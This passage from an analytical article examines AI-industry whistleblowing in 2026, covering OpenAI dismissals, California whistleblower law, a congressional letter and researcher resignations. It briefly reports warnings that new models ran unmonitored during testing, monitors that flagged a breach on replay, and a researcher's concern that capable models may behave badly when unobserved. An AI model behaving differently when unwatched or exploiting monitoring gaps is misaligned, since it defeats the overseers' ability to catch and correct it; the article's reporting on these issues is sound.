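They would have a better case if they argued that OpenAI used the outside contacts as an excuse to punish them for what they had said internally. They would then have to show that they had warned about a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk. Balesni had written publicly that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. That outcome would be catastrophic, but a general worry about where the industry is heading is not very specific. A warning that a particular model had become too hard to monitor for its intended use would be much stronger. Nobody has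 published the internal messages that would show which kind of warning he gave.

Under section 1102.5, they would instead need to have reported a suspected violation, such as OpenAI ignoring its own safety framework or misleading the public about Astra. Nothing public suggests that any of the three did so. The section's exception for trade secrets could also count against them, since the design of a new model is an obvious trade secret. Anthropic also protects such designs in its agreement to give METR "employee-like access". It tells staff to share information but excludes model architectures, which it considers too likely to leak.

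If the researchers could link their dismissal to a protected warning, the burden of proof would shift to OpenAI. The company could hardly meet that burden without describing the breach, which it has so far refused to do. There are no news reports of a lawsuit, however, and it isn't clear whether any of the three has complained to the state.

It is also unclear whether they were whistleblowers. They say they revealed nothing confidential, which would mean they did not expose a hidden hazard. If OpenAI is right, they may have revealed a commercially valuable design rather than a danger.

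### The letter from Congress and the warnings about monitoring

On the day the news broke, Representative Greg Casar asked what OpenAI was hiding and promised to demand answers, Common Dreams reports. On 29 October he and nineteen other House Democrats wrote to Altman about the dismissal of "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the three employees had shared, with whom, and why that was a reason to dismiss them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they wanted a promise that OpenAI would not dismiss staff who share safety information.

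The letter contained 11 sets of questions and a deadline of 13 November. No reply appears to be public. The signatories belonged to the minority party and could not compel a reply, but from January their party will control the House and its committees' subpoena power.

The letter also describes a case that may be more important than the dismissals. According to the letter, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that slowing the tests down would delay the models' release. The lawmakers took this allegation from *The New York Times* rather than directly from the people involved.

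Other evidence makes the claim plausible. In August, Representative Casar had asked OpenAI about reports that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that nobody monitored by default. On the day of the October letter, OpenAI said that when it replayed the attack, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. An alarm is easier to build for an attack that has already happened, but the replay still suggests that better monitoring could have given the company time to act.

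The lawmakers said OpenAI's reply to the August questions did not mention the employees' warnings. Representative Casar had already complained that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had been as open as he had asked them to be (*Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026).

There is no report that OpenAI punished the two employees. If it had, SB 53 might have protected them. A warning sent through the act's anonymous channel should have reached the directors within the quarter, and someone less concerned about the launch date might have read it. Nobody outside the company knows whether the two employees used that channel.

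### A resignation over culture

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026, having written much of what the public had read about the safety of its models. He led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports on 12 major launches. In a resignation essay quoted by thezvi, he said companies were not being nearly careful enough, but that people needed to look "deeper than specific rules or new laws" and talk about culture.

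He wants AI laboratories to have the culture of nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He wrote that in three and a half years at OpenAI, he never knowingly met a colleague who had experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe. He also thinks that nobody yet knows how to make more capable models behave well when no one is watching, and that researchers must solve this before companies build them.

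Joshua Achiam, who still works at OpenAI, called the central criticism "substantial and correct". thezvi agrees that a company determined to get around its rules will succeed, but argues that rules, laws and culture all matter.

Robinson's argument is strongest where the law depends on judgement. SB 53 can make a company publish an assessment, but it can't make a tired team run one more test on a result that looks wrong. But the comparison with power plants and airports weakens his case, because both developed their careful habits under strict rules and have regulators who can shut them down. Culture alone may not produce the same habits at a company racing its rivals.

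In the passages thezvi quotes, Robinson criticises how OpenAI works but doesn't accuse it of suppressing a finding or falsifying a report. He had already quit the job that a whistleblower law would have protected.

### Why AI researchers talk more than tobacco scientists did

Robinson was one of many AI employees who spoke up in 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with a public warning that AI might wipe out humanity, and several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns. In July, after the Hugging Face attack, staff at the leading developers had begun signing "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for slower development. Wang counted 1,386 signatures, including her own, and guessed that this was 8 to 10% of everyone who works at these companies. No comparable group of cigarette company scientists ever petitioned for slower sales, and DeNoble could not discuss his rat experiments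 even at internal meetings.

Whistleblower law explains little of this difference. The Right to Warn letter predates SB 53, and neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 protects a petition addressed to the public. California's long-standing refusal to enforce most noncompete agreements probably matters more, because it lets a researcher who falls out with one laboratory move to another.

That freedom is valuable because the best researchers are scarce. Companies have offered a few of them packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026). An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to take safety seriously to keep such people. After researchers criticised a pro-AI political group, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, scrapped a plan to give it another $25 million. Wigand was also well paid, but he was a biochemist with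 a sick child, and his industry had only a handful of employers, all of which wanted to keep the same secrets.

Wealth can make it easier or harder to speak up. A researcher who has already sold some shares can afford to resign, but one whose wealth is still in company shares has more to lose than Wigand did, as the exit agreements of 2024 showed.

Professional habits also matter. Several AI companies began as research laboratories that valued openness, and they let staff argue about company policy on social media. Shortly before his dismissal, Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. It also helps that the dissenters often agree with their bosses. Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both endorsed the idea of pacing AI development, whereas a cigarette scientist who called nicotine addictive contradicted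 the company's defence in court.

The letters and resignation essays mostly contain opinions about AI in general, whereas the tobacco companies suppressed particular results, so the contrast with tobacco is smaller than it looks. A thousand people can sign a petition without revealing any such results. When OpenAI believed that employees had passed on internal information, it examined their phones and dismissed them. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. Contractors who test models have even less protection, because SB 53 does not cover them and rival companies are not offering them millions.
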